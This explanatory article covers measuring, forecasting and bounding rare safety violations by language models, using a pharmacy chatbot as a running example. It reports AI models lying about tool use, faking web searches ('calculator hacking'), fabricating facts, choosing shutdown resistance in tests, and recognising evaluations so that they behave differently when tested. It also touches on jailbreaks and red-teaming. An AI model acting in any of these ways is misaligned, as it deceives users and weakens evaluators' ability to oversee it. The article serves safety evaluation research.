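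Even a model that behaves well can be hard to certify. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which makes the whole tree too large to explore, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled chains and bounded the violation probability only for the answer that followed each one. On the toxicity task, 301 of 500 chains from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking reached a decision to refuse, but the program could prove only one of the 301 answer distributions safe, because a refusal can take so many forms that most of them fall below the tolerance.

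The researchers also used their 300 prompts to estimate what fraction of a larger set is risky. With 95% confidence, every model was risky on at least 42% of the email prompts. This is another lower bound, because undecided prompts count as not risky. To claim safety, a deployer would have to count them as risky.

Other work has produced similarly loose bounds. *Lumos* (2025) combined ten prompts with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to defeat a model's safety training. For Llama-3.2-3B, the median lower and upper bounds on the probability of a safe answer were 57% and 100%. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) describes how to tighten an upper bound by leaving out branches that fail a validity check and so can no longer lead to the event in question. For instance, if the pharmacy's software discards malformed answers, the pharmacy needn't count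 them as possible violations.

### A limit that holds for every prompt

A bound for one prompt may not hold for another. Domain certification, a method from Emde and colleagues, gives an upper bound on the probability of one particular output text at a time, and that bound holds for every possible prompt. The method adds a second, much smaller language model called a guide, which developers train only on permitted text, such as medical questions and answers. The guide never receives the user's prompt.

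Suppose the main model writes an answer *y* of *N* tokens to a prompt *x*. Let *L*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that it gives to this answer, and *G*(*y*) the probability that the guide gives to the same text. The system releases the answer only if:

*L*(*y*|*x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*)

The deployer chooses *k*, and a higher value makes the test more lenient. If the answer fails, the main model tries again, up to *T* times in all, and then the system abstains. Emde and colleagues prove that for every prompt:

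probability of releasing *y* ≤ 2^(*kN*) × *T* × *G*(*y*)

The proof has two cases. If *y* fails the test for a given prompt *x*, the system never releases it, so the probability of release is zero. If *y* passes, the main model generates it with a probability of at most 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*) on each try, so the probability over *T* tries is at most *T* times that. The prompt *x* doesn't appear in this limit, so the limit is the same whatever the user types.

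The test rejects an answer that the main model is too likely to write, which helps protect against attacks. If an attacker makes the model almost certain to write instructions for tax fraud, *L*(*y*|*x*) rises and the text fails. The text can pass only if the main model was unlikely to write it in the first place.

Suppose the forbidden text has 20 tokens and the guide gives each a probability of 1 in 1,000. With *k* = 5 and one try, the limit is (32/1,000)²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. With *k* = 10, it is (1,024/1,000)²⁰, which is more than 1 and therefore doesn't constrain the probability.

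A strict limit also blocks good answers. Emde and colleagues built a medical system from Llama-3-8B and a guide model about a fortieth of its size, and treated questions and answers on other subjects as forbidden. To get the limit below 10⁻⁵ for every forbidden text in their test set, they had to reject 15% of the permitted texts. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, they gave credit only when the main model chose the right answer and the system accepted the reference answer.

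| Limit for each forbidden test text | Score on PubMedQA |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

The strictest limit eliminated more than a third of the correct answers. Allowing more tries can recover some of them, but it raises the limit in proportion to the number of tries.

The limit applies to each forbidden text separately, and many small probabilities can add up. If there are a trillion ways to explain tax fraud and each has a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, the limits sum to 100, which doesn't constrain the total probability because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compute the sum, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length and nobody can precisely describe all the forbidden ones. They instead report the highest limit in a finite test set, but a forbidden text outside that set could have a higher one.

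The same algebra does limit the total probability of writing any forbidden text of *N* tokens to 2^(*kN*) × *T* times the guide's total probability of writing one. With *k* = 5, *N* = 20 and one try, getting this limit below one in a billion would require the guide's total to be below about 10⁻³⁹, which is too small for any sampling test to confirm.

The pharmacy has a more basic problem, because an illegal dose looks much like a legal one. A guide trained on pharmacy answers might give "200 mg" nearly the same probability as "100 mg" in the same sentence. Domain certification could therefore keep the chatbot from discussing tax fraud without doing much to prevent illegal doses. Emde and colleagues say that their guide probably can't separate similar sentences with opposite meanings. It also can't be used to check whether an answer fits the question. In their example, "Once a year" is a good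 answer when someone asks a tax chatbot how often to file a return, but a bad one when they ask how often to shower.

### Limits that code can check exactly

The pharmacy can get a much stronger guarantee by restricting what the chatbot may write about doses. Suppose the model only fills in a form with two numbers, tablets per dose and doses per day. Ordinary code multiplies the two numbers together and then by 25 mg, withholds any daily total above 100 mg, and turns the remaining forms into sentences. As long as the code and the tablet strength are correct, no illegal dose reaches a customer through the form, whatever the model's violation probability, so the pharmacy doesn't need to estimate it.

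Unlike truncation, constrained decoding prevents the model from writing an illegal form. At each step, the software sets the probability of every rule-breaking token to zero and rescales the rest. The tool Outlines, for example, turns a description of the permitted format into a finite state machine, a simple program that keeps track of which tokens may come next. The pharmacy's version could allow one tablet up to four times a day but two tablets only up to twice a day, so it would block "two tablets four times a day", which truncation let through.

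These guarantees depend on the software that enforces them. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six constrained-decoding systems on 10,000 real format descriptions and found gaps in what they could handle. The pharmacy should therefore also check the finished form with separate code. Neither safeguard covers free-text comments that the chatbot adds beside the form.

A valid form can still contain bad advice, since a patient with failing kidneys may need far less than the legal maximum. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs but Reveals a Scale-Dependent Semantic Gap* (2026) cites earlier work in which constraints led models to produce text that was valid at each step but wrong in meaning. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues for testing the model, prompt, decoding method, format and checks as one system, because measuring only model accuracy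 or format validity can miss how these parts interact.

Exact checks also work for an agent's actions. The pharmacy can use software that inspects each action before it happens and blocks any refund above €50 or any attempt to delete a database. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that such a monitor can stop every forbidden action without stopping a permitted one, provided it has an exact list of forbidden actions and can see and stop every action. Monitoring is harder when the action is allowed but its content may not be, as with an email to a customer about doses.

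### Rules that no program can check perfectly

Amer and colleagues also study guards, programs that read an output and decide whether to block it. They call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that if a model can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists only when some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the rule forbids it, because an exact guard would itself be such an algorithm.

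For some rules there is no such algorithm. One example is a rule that the chatbot must never write a program that deletes customer records when run. If a line that deletes the records is added to the end of a program that doesn't otherwise touch them, the new program breaks the rule exactly when the original finishes. An exact guard could therefore also be used to determine which programs finish, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for all programs. For a rule like this, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes, and a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

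Infinitely many mistakes can still be very rare, and Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem implies no minimum error rate in practice. Some finite list of texts covers more than 99.9999% of what a model writes. A guard that released only the permitted texts on that list would never release a forbidden text, and it would block a permitted one less than once in a million outputs. Such a guard exists for every rule, although for some rules no general method can construct it. The theorem also doesn't apply to a model with a maximum output length, because such a model can produce only finitely many texts. A table with a verdict on each text would be an exact guard, though nobody could compile one for a real chatbot.

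For rules about the meaning or effect of an output, Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate, together with the expected use and the kind of attacker. This is close to a violation budget. They also warn against assuming that blocking an output is harmless. If the pharmacy blocked every answer that mentions more than 100 mg, a customer who had just taken 200 mg by mistake might not get the advice to call a doctor.

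## Can a small evaluation forecast a large deployment?

The pharmacy might test a new chatbot on 1,000 prompts and then release it to customers who send a million a month. Even if none of the test replies contains a violation, the violation rate could be as high as 0.3%. Researchers have tried two ways to get a more precise forecast. One measures how close each test prompt comes to producing a violation, then extrapolates to the riskier prompts that a larger deployment will bring. The other gives real conversations to the new model before its release and counts the violations in its replies.

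### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Two prompts that both give clean outputs in a test can have very different violation probabilities, such as 1 in 50 and one in a billion. Jones and colleagues therefore measure the violation probability *p* of each test prompt and convert it into a score:

score = −ln(−ln *p*)

For a probability of 1.1%, −ln *p* is about 4.5, and the score is −ln 4.5, or −1.5. Riskier prompts have higher scores. Any number, positive or negative, is a valid score, so extending a trend in the scores never gives a probability above 100%.

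The next step relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three standard distributions. Let *S* be the share of prompts that score above a given level. If the maximum follows the distribution called Gumbel, the logarithm of *S* falls in a nearly straight line among the highest scores:

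ln *S* = *a* × score + *b*

Jones and colleagues expected a Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with how steadily language models improve with more training. This argument is loose, so the method depends on whether real scores lie on a line.

To fit the line, the tester ranks the scores. With 1,000 test prompts, about one prompt in 1,000 should score above the highest test score, about two in 1,000 above the second highest, and so on. The tester then plots the logarithms of these shares against the ten highest scores and fits a straight line by least squares. The slope *a* is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores.

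The pharmacy wants to know the score *Q*(*n*) that one prompt in *n* exceeds, which is roughly the score of the riskiest prompt among *n*. At that score, *S* is 1/*n*, and the logarithm of 1/*n* is −ln *n*. Therefore:

−ln *n* = *a* × *Q*(*n*) + *b*, so *Q*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*

The formula printed in Jones and colleagues' paper subtracts *b* where it should add it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the correct version in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*.

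Suppose the pharmacy's tests give a score of −1.5 at 100 prompts and −1.2 at 1,000. The score rises by 0.3 for every tenfold increase in prompts, so *a* is −7.68 and *b* is −16.12. Converting each score back with *p* = exp(−exp(−score)) gives:

| Number of prompts | Score | Violation probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | −1.2 | 3.6% |
| 10,000 | −0.9 | 8.5% |
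| 100,000 | −0.6 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.3 | 26% |

In a month of a million different prompts, the pharmacy should therefore expect at least one prompt that produces an illegal dose about 25% of the times it is asked. The misprinted formula would put that rate at 98%.

The same line can also be used to estimate how rare prompts with a given risk are. A violation probability of 50% corresponds to a score of 0.37, which the line reaches at about 170 million prompts, so about one prompt in 170 million should be that risky. Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one violation across many prompts. They draw simulated prompts at random, taking the common ones from the test results and the rare ones from the line.

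A forecast for the riskiest prompt is most useful if somebody is likely to find that prompt and repeat it. It is less useful for estimating the violation rate. In the example, the riskiest 1% of prompts each have a violation probability of at least 1.1%, so they cause at least 113 violations per million answers, while the riskiest one-millionth of prompts can cause at most one violation per million answers.

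### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics, intended to draw out harmful information. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest violation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base models.

For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which they call the log-normal method. Its forecasts depend mostly on ordinary prompts instead of the riskiest ones. The table converts the average errors they reported from a logarithmic scale into factors, so 10 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

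| Quantity forecast | Typical error, line through the ten riskiest | Typical error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Violation probability of the riskiest prompt | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of prompts above a chosen risk | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test prompts | 19 times | 330 times |

The line was much more accurate than the log-normal method, but its error was still large, at a factor of 47. For the riskiest prompt, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If the two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. More test prompts helped. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten.

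The line underestimated the risk of the worst prompt in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues say an unbiased method would underestimate half the time. But even a perfect value of *Q*(*n*) would fall below the riskiest of *n* prompts about 63% of the time, because each prompt has a 1 in *n* chance of exceeding it and only one needs to. The line's forecasts therefore tended to be too high, which is the safer direction for a pharmacy.

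According to Schwarzer and Niekum, the tendency arises because the fit treats the highest of 1,000 scores as one that about 1 in 1,000 prompts would beat. The true share varies from test to test and, on a logarithmic scale, is usually smaller. The top score is therefore usually rarer than the fit implies, so the fitted scores climb too quickly.

Two other experiments gave smaller errors. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions that included a misaligned option, such as resisting a shutdown. The prompts were 100,000 sets of instructions that a business might give its assistant. The forecast of the highest probability of choosing the misaligned option was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. But when the researchers averaged over groups of questions, the two methods were about equally accurate.

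The other experiment used 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku, each checked for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 when assuming that no later prompt would be riskier than the riskiest test prompt. These forecasts were easier because they covered at most 10,000 prompts and most of the probabilities that mattered were far from tiny.

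### When the line misleads

A line through ten points is sensitive to which prompts are in the test. If the pharmacy's true scores rise by 0.2 instead of 0.3 for each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest of a million prompts has a violation probability of 16%, and if they rise by 0.4, it is 37%.

The tail may also not be straight. Suppose the pharmacy's scores follow a normal distribution that passes through the same two values, −1.5 at 100 prompts and −1.2 at 1,000. The score at a million prompts is then −0.55, and the violation probability is 18%, lower than the straight line's forecast of 26%. If the tail were heavier than the line, the forecast would be too low.

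A rare kind of prompt is more dangerous for the forecast. Suppose one customer in 100,000 pastes in a long discharge letter from a foreign hospital, and the chatbot then states an illegal dose 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 1% chance of including such a letter, while a month with a million prompts will include about ten. The pharmacy would fit its line to ordinary questions and forecast a 26% chance of an illegal dose for the worst prompt, when the actual chance is 90%. No method could predict how the chatbot responds to the letters from ordinary questions alone if the two are unrelated.

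Schwarzer and Niekum found signs of this problem in real prompts. They used toxic messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tried. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to about 2,000, and the highest probability was about 60 times the forecast. Jones and colleagues' prompts all came from one set of instructions to one model, so they may have been more alike than real messages.

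The method also assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test cases where the distributions differ, and they note that attackers adapt. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a model had to keep a password secret. The squared error of the forecast more than quadrupled when the test prompts were all of the mildest type but the later ones were not.

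Another weakness is how the tester measures *p*. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes a single run of the model to compute. For the pharmacy, this might be "You can take 200 mg a day". But a chatbot can recommend 200 mg in many other ways, so the probability of one sentence understates the risk, perhaps by far more for some prompts than for others. Estimating the probability of any violation is better, and Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates to forecast the highest risk among rewordings they had held back.

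Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a simulated deployment, and train the model so that the forecast from the test matches the result in the deployment. On new passwords, this cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold in a small model and also made leaks much rarer. The training needs a safeguard, because a model that leaks consistently is also easy to forecast. In a version without the safeguard, the forecast improved but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. They also tested only the kinds of prompt that they had trained on, so their results don't cover new kinds, such as the pharmacy's foreign hospital letters.

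### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI forecasts violation rates without extrapolating a tail. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
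3. Have another model grade the replies. The share it flags for each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast.
4. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's live replies and compare.

The pharmacy could do this by putting last month's questions to its new chatbot. The test would then have the same mix of questions that customers asked, so the share of answers flagged would directly estimate the violation rate over that month's traffic.

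Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. They fixed the final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the live results, and made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

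OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the live rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. This error is far smaller than those in the tail forecasts, but an average over hundreds of thousands of conversations is also much easier to predict than the single worst prompt among them.

The simulation was also good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the live rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7. In three of their six misses, the difficult prompts showed no change because none of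 the models failed any of the prompts about extremism.

A simpler baseline, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had, was much more accurate than the difficult prompts. The simulation was closer than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and there was no evidence that it was better overall (*p* = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the other 9, it was closer in only 3, because its own errors were larger than the changes.

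The table shows some of the results, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, and the forecast was 21 times too low. At a billion replies a day, that would mean a forecast of 17,000 cases and an actual count of 352,000. A developer with a daily violation budget between those two figures would have approved the release on that forecast and exceeded the budget on the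 first day.

The method might still have helped catch the same behaviour earlier. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and nobody had listed it as a category. Williams and colleagues later found it by running an automated search for new problems over simulated GPT-5.1 replies. This is only one success, though, and the fault was fairly common and already known to the researchers.

### Why the forecasts missed

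To find out where the forecast errors came from, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write replies to conversations from its own live traffic. Because the users' messages matched those in deployment, any remaining difference from the live rate had to come from the software around the model, such as search tools that behaved differently in the simulation. These software differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live software, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

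The researchers suspect that the main cause was a different program for sampling replies, which they say they have since fixed. This gives the pharmacy a reason to test the chatbot with the same settings, medicines database and safety filters it will use with customers.

Changes in what users asked caused less error but still mattered. The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. OpenAI was also adjusting its instructions to the models during those weeks, so changes in what users asked may not explain all of the variation. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations available, because older ones may be a poor guide to what users will ask after release.

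The simulation also covers only the next reply. If a new model's manner leads customers to ask different follow-up questions, the old conversations won't include them. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no clear improvement from simulating several turns.

Checking a forecast against live traffic doesn't catch the grader's mistakes. The same model graded the replies before and after release, so if it wrongly flags 20 harmless replies in 100,000 both times, the forecast and the live rate can agree even though both are too high. The factor of 1.5 therefore measures how well OpenAI predicted its grader's count.

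### Agents and outsiders

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may call hundreds of tools, and the files and websites it used last month have changed since. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate tool responses in about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A third model then saw a real and a simulated ending to the same task and was asked to pick the real one. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator a copy of the code as it was at the time, the original session, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. The error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. Rates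 of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's simulated sessions were also close to those in its real sessions. This is good evidence that the simulation is realistic, though it doesn't test a forecast for a new model.

OpenAI has kept using the method. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, it reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 Codex tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol had received.

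Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, so the researchers tried the same procedure on 100,000 WildChat conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. They found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. The WildChat messages, though written years earlier, even revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the right rate. But errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely linked to agents, such as lying about tools. Most WildChat conversations are very short, and 3% of those sampled contained only a greeting.

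A pharmacy with no chatbot yet is in a similar position, because it has no logs to replay. It could start with questions customers have emailed its staff. People may well ask a chatbot different things, so the pharmacy should redo the forecast after a small trial.

### When a model knows it is being tested

A forecast of violations is too low if the model behaves better in tests than with customers. Evaluators worry about this because models can often tell the two apart. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified 99 to 100% of sessions from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

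They also examined the reasoning that the model wrote before answering. This reasoning mentioned possible grading or oversight 0.12% of the time in real conversations and 0.08% in simulated ones. In tests designed to elicit cheating or scheming, the figures were 76% and 62%. Such reasoning also appeared to influence the model's decisions much more often in those tests than in the simulation.

Replayed conversations look real because everything before the last reply is real. This advantage may matter more with newer models. In September 2026, the news site Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra mentioned much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it was being tested, and that the outside evaluator Apollo Research thought this made its own tests of Astra less informative. OpenAI also acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested limits what its alignment evaluations show.

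A model could also recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. If later models learn to detect small differences between simulated and real tools, replay would lose much of its advantage, and the developer might discover this only by comparing the forecast with live traffic.

### Hard prompts and ordinary prompts

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means searching for prompts that make a model misbehave. It is usually the quickest way to find a violation, but the failure rates it produces can be far higher than those in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that 17.8% of GPT-5.5's replies to difficult prompts about harassment were unsafe. On a sample of ordinary conversations, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of replies might break the harassment policy, before other safeguards were applied. The first figure is more than 300 times the second, and the card warns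 that error rates on the difficult prompts are "not representative of average production traffic".

No fixed factor converts the failure rate on difficult prompts into the failure rate in live use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of difficult prompts that drew help with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the live rate of such replies fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000. Developers choose difficult prompts because earlier models failed on them, so these prompts cover old weaknesses thoroughly but may have little to do with what users now ask.

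Suppose the pharmacy hires a team that finds 30 prompts that make the chatbot state an illegal dose. The pharmacy can't tell from these results how often customers will send prompts like them. If the rate is once in 1,000 messages, the problem is urgent, but at once in a billion the pharmacy may never see one outside the test. Pinterest could correct for choosing risky posts because it knew each post's chance of selection, but nobody knows the chance that a red-teamer would think of a particular prompt.

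The pharmacy should still fix the 30 prompts. An attacker chooses prompts deliberately rather than drawing them at random from customer traffic. They can use one that no ordinary customer would ever send, and one such prompt is enough to leak home addresses.

### Which forecast suits which rate?

Replay works when violations are common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain about one violation. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, the same sample would contain about ten, which is enough to tell a rare problem from a growing one if the judge has classified them correctly.

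The pharmacy could test for lower violation rates by replaying more questions. It receives 12 million questions a year, and at one violation per million, the new chatbot would produce about 12 violations. The pharmacy might be able to afford to generate the answers, but the judge's false alarms would probably outnumber the violations many times over.

For rarer events, the pharmacy can extrapolate from prompt-level probabilities, because a prompt with a violation probability of one in 10 million still contributes a score even if none of its sampled outputs contains a violation. The prompts should come from real customer questions, since a line fitted to invented ones may describe a different tail. Only the ten riskiest prompts determine the line, so the pharmacy can take a few samples for every prompt and then focus on the riskiest. Without access to token probabilities, it can't estimate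 the smallest violation probabilities.

A high tail forecast is a good reason to delay a release and look for the cause. A low forecast is much less trustworthy, because the forecasts on real toxic prompts were too low for every model tested. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion extends the line 1,000 times further than that, and no results show that it stays straight.

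## How does a deployer decide whether to release one output?

After the pharmacy's chatbot writes an answer, the pharmacy can still withhold it from the customer. This is called abstention, and the customer can instead get a refusal, a stock reply or a referral to a human pharmacist. The software usually can't determine with certainty whether an answer contains an illegal dose, so the pharmacy needs a rule for deciding whether to release the answer given the probability that it does.

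### Weighing benefit against harm

Suppose each answer that the chatbot gives directly saves €2 compared with a referral, and an illegal dose does €10,000 of harm on average (both figures are invented). If an answer has a probability *p* of being a violation, releasing it brings an expected gain of 2 − 10,000 × *p* euros. The pharmacy should therefore release the answer when:

*p* < benefit / harm

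Here the limit is 1 in 5,000, but the benefit of answering depends on the question. A customer who has already taken too much and can't reach a pharmacist may lose far more than €2 from a refusal, which justifies a higher limit.

A deployer that doesn't want to put a price on an injury can start from its violation budget instead. Suppose the pharmacy's model gives a million answers a month, of which 900,000 each have a violation probability of 1 in 10 million, 90,000 have 1 in 100,000, and 10,000 have 1 in 1,000. The three groups should produce 0.09, 0.9 and 10 violations. With a budget of one violation a month, the pharmacy can release the first two groups and withhold the third, which is 1% of the answers. This choice still implies a price of between €2,000 and €200,000 for an illegal dose.

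*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) compares this kind of rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 rule for classifiers that may decline to answer. *UCCI* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a system passes difficult questions to a stronger, more expensive model. It proves that, among rules based on one uncertainty score, a threshold on the calibrated error probability meets an accuracy target at the lowest cost. The proof assumes that the stronger model's accuracy doesn't depend on which questions it receives, which is doubtful if the same questions are hard for both models.

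### One score can cover very different risks

The release rule uses the violation probability of each answer, which a score calibrated in aggregate may not provide. Suppose a million answers each have a score of 1 in 10,000, but 990,000 of them have a true risk of one in a million and the other 10,000 have a true risk of 1 in 100. Together they should produce about 101 violations, so the score is about right on average. The pharmacy releases them all, although each risky answer has an expected harm of €100 and a benefit of only €2. Withholding only the risky answers would prevent about 99% of the violations.

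The pharmacy could calibrate the score separately for groups such as kidney patients or questions about children. Ideally it would calibrate it for each case, but Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* why that is impossible without further assumptions. In their example, a doctor tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, such as by 10 to 15 mmHg. The doctor's ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. Earlier proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman showed that no useful method can guarantee 95% for each patient, whatever the population looks like. If patients' features vary continuously, the ranges would have to be infinitely wide on average, because the data can't rule out an abrupt change at one exact combination of features.

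The pharmacy faces a similar problem because customers word many questions in new ways. Without an assumption that links a new question to old ones, the pharmacy cannot use past answers to estimate the new question's risk. It can then guarantee a low risk for every such question only by withholding nearly every answer. Questions that customers repeat word for word are an exception because the pharmacy can test them directly.

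Barber and colleagues also studied a weaker guarantee, which requires 95% accuracy in every subgroup that includes at least 10% of patients. A method that is right for 99.5% of all patients achieves this, because even if all its errors fall on one such subgroup, they affect at most 5% of it. The researchers prove that no method can do essentially better than this crude approach. By the same arithmetic, if the pharmacy could get its overall violation rate down to 1 in a million, the rate would be at most 1 in 10,000 in every group that makes up at least 1% of its traffic.

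Guarantees for particular groups, such as kidney patients, are easier to achieve if the deployer names the groups in advance and has enough data for them.

### What a filter lets through

Many deployers use a filter that simply blocks or passes each output. Suppose the chatbot has a violation rate of 1 in 10,000, and the filter catches 95% of violations but also blocks 1% of clean outputs. Per billion outputs, the result is:

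| | Violations | Clean outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Released | 5,000 | 989,901,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 999,900,000 |

The filter reduces the violation rate among released outputs to about 5 in a million. Of the outputs it blocks, 0.94% are violations, far above the pharmacy's limit of 1 in 5,000, so blocking them is worthwhile even though more than 99% are clean.

A stricter setting may not be worthwhile. Suppose it catches 99% of violations but blocks 5% of clean outputs. It stops another 4,000 violations, which saves €40 million, but blocks another 40 million clean outputs, which costs €80 million. Violations still make up about 1 in 500 of all blocked outputs, but only 1 in 10,000 of the additional outputs blocked by the stricter setting. The pharmacy should use the second figure when deciding whether to tighten the filter.

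The pharmacy also has to check the filter's miss rate. By the rule of three, the filter has to catch all of about 60 known violations to show that this rate is below 5%, and all of about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

A second filter seems a cheaper way to get there. If each filter misses 5% of violations and the misses are independent, both miss only 0.25%, or 250 violations per billion outputs. In general, if the miss rates are *a* and *b*, and *ρ* is the correlation between the two filters' misses:

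joint miss rate = *a* × *b* + *ρ* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

With a correlation of 0.3, the joint miss rate is 1.7%, and 1,675 violations get through instead of 250. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found that multiplying separately measured miss rates understated what a full set of safeguards let through.

### Choosing a release threshold

Other filters give each output a risk score, and the deployer releases everything at or below a chosen threshold. If a developer tries several thresholds on labelled data and keeps the one that looks best, that threshold may do worse on new data. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tuned thresholds to keep the refusal rate for harmless prompts within a set limit, but the rate exceeded that limit on new prompts.

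Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, provide a correction for this. The deployer collects a calibration set, here *n* labelled outputs with their risk scores, and chooses a target *a* for the share of all outputs that are both released and violations. It then picks the highest threshold for which:

(violations released from the calibration set + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *a*

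With 99,999 calibration outputs and a target of 1 in 10,000, the threshold may release up to nine of the labelled violations. With 9,999 outputs it must release none, since (0 + 1) / 10,000 equals the target. With fewer than 9,999, no threshold satisfies the rule, so the pharmacy has to withhold everything.

The rule works as if the next output were added to the calibration set, making *n* + 1 outputs. Its label is unknown, so it is counted as a released violation, the worst case, which explains the extra 1. At the chosen threshold, therefore, at most a share *a* of the *n* + 1 outputs are released violations, whatever the new output turns out to be.

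The chosen threshold can't be higher than the highest threshold that would meet the target if all *n* + 1 labels were known. If all the outputs come from the same traffic in random order, each is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the new output is a released violation at that highest threshold is at most *a*. Lowering the threshold can't add released violations, so the chance at the chosen threshold is also at most *a*. The bound holds even if the risk score is poor, though the pharmacy may then have to withhold most of its answers.

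### A guarantee on average

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the guarantee averages over both the new output and the calibration set. But a deployer normally draws one calibration set and applies the resulting threshold to millions of outputs.

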